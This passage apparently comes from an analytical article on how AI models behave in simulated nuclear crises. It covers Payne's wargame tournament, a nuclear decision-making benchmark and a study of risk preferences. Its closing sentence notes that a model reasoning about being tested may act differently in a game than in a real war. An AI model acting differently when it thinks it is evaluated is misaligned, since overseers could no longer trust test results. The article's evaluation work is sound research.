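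The test also gave the models help that a government would not have. The researchers chose the turning points and wrote the questions after the war had begun, so a model asked whether Iran might disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz did not need to think of that possibility itself.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (February 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each game had two fictional powers, one with the larger arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

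On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn. The models had 30 possible actions, described only in words. Payne gave each action a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game.

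Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The forecast figures below cover the whole tournament, but the wins and losses exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
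| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

An average error of 85 is fairly large. It is more than the distance between a formal protest and a full-scale conventional assault, though less than the distance between a nuclear threat and a limited nuclear strike. But the models did notice each other's habits. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely escalated far, even when it was losing, and its opponents learned that they could safely press it.

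This lesson misled the models when a game had a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude wrote that its opponent's resolve might be weakening. Claude also wrote that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back, but it forecast only a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game.

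In a 20-turn game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and predicted that it would choose all-out conventional war on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it explained as an attempt to force a halt before turn 20. An observer who started with no opinion either way and counted restrained turns the way the two analysts counted successful firings would have given a nineteenth restrained turn a 95% chance after the first eighteen. But on all those turns a losing player still had time to recover, so no number of them would have shown what GPT-5.2 would do when it ran out of time.

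In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but forecast one more threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war, so Gemini's forecast was better than the result made it look. Payne had built random accidents into the game, giving any action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one. An accident also turned the tactical strikes in the 20-turn game into all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. It did so by turn 4 against GPT-5.2, in the same first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2's final warning became war.

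Payne thinks the models failed to turn accurate warnings into accurate predictions. The format may exaggerate this failure, because each model had to forecast a single action. A player who thinks there is a 70% chance of restraint and a 30% chance of a nuclear strike will correctly name restraint as the most likely action. The mistake would be to then ignore the 30% chance of a strike. Claude's loss is better evidence of this mistake, because Claude read GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness and kept pressing.

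### Why no model conceded

The list of actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, but no model picked any of them in roughly 650 choices. Models de-escalated only by using less force. The most accommodating action they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

Payne suggests that models may learn escalation more easily than surrender during training, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's scoring is a simpler explanation. A side that conceded while its opponent advanced would lose territory, and it could not trade a concession for a settlement that both sides preferred to war. In the bargaining model, such settlements nearly always exist. A player that never concedes in this game might therefore still concede in a negotiation where such a settlement is possible.

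Payne also acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' stories. In one scenario, both sides read that whoever hesitated faced total annihilation. In another, they read that "all options must be considered" because defeat would destroy the regime. These instructions encourage force with or without a deadline. With only 21 games, a few accidents or unusual choices could change the results a good deal.

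Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the tournament's games, but he counted every action valued at 450 or more, and two of those actions are threats against cities or preparations for a strike. In the second scenario of Schneider's wargame, 9% of human teams used nuclear weapons, but the human teams played under different rules and wrote only one plan, so comparing the two figures does not show how much more aggressive the models were. In a more useful comparison from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, though their game had no nuclear options.

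### The same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave models far more questions and a much simpler task. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each version to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the answer choices, and collected about 380,000 responses.

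In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but in all eight of its deadline games against other models it reached the part of the ladder that Payne counted as nuclear use. In the benchmark, it gave advice once and always had the option of not escalating, while in the games it played a leader who might lose everything within a few turns. Neither result represents how it generally behaves when nuclear weapons are involved, and a government that had seen only the benchmark result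 would have been badly surprised by the model's choices in the games.

Models also sometimes gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. A model with an 85% chance of giving its usual answer on each run would produce a similar result, with all five runs agreeing about 44% of the time. More worryingly, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 24% of prompts. A staff officer who asked only once might get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war that a second run would not have produced.

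Repeating the question would expose such instability, but consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58% of its answers), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%).

The country being advised affected the models' choices more than added pressure did. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Telling them that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, because the countries' real nuclear doctrines also differ. Language may matter too. They cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended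 a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 99% of their answers on that subject, so testing that subject alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

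### Cautious about bets

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. The choice is similar to Ellsberg's urn problem but simpler. They describe the model's ambiguity aversion as nearly complete. That is much stronger than the mild aversion typical of the people Dembo and colleagues studied. When the odds were known, the model followed expected value closely.

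The choice does not show how strongly the model preferred known odds. If it treated the unknown odds as even, both bets were worth the same, and the slightest preference would decide the choice every time. A better test would lower the known chance of winning until the model switched to the other bet. If it switched at 49%, its caution would hardly matter in practice, but if it still took the known bet at 20%, it would be giving up much of its chance of winning to avoid uncertainty.

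The model's attitude to ordinary risk was also easy to change. When Tak and colleagues prompted it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more than the safe payment. When they prompted it to act angry, it gambled more. A crisis briefing written in an alarming tone might have a similar effect to the fear prompt, but fear would not necessarily make a model choose peace. A model that avoids unknown odds may attack first if waiting looks more uncertain, as may a government that judges every option by its worst case. In the scenario that threatened annihilation, Payne described waiting as the more dangerous choice.

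### From games to real decisions

These studies do not show a general tendency in AI models toward either caution or confident extrapolation when they face the unknown. GPT-5.2's opponents relied too heavily on its past restraint, while some newer models rejected the obvious precedent in the Iran war. The information available to the models probably explains this difference better than the newer models being wiser. The newer models could read hundreds of articles about what had changed, while the players in the nuclear games had little more than the scenario and the other side's earlier moves.

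Role-play also differs from deployment. A model playing an invented premier may be trying to produce a good story about a premier, and its training data include a great deal of Cold War strategy. A defence ministry would give a model the ministry's own instructions, documents and software tools, and people would review the advice. The reviewers might catch a rash recommendation, or trust it because it sounds well reasoned. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each configured system separately.

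Developers have since replaced the models in Payne's tournament with newer ones. The war study included later versions from the same three companies, but they analysed a conflict rather than trying to win one, so the study cannot show whether they would still be surprised by a deadline. Rerunning the tournament with current models would help, especially if they played the same scenario with and without a deadline, under rules that reward a settlement. The results might still not carry over to a real crisis, because a model that reasons about being tested, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, may act differently in a game than in a war.
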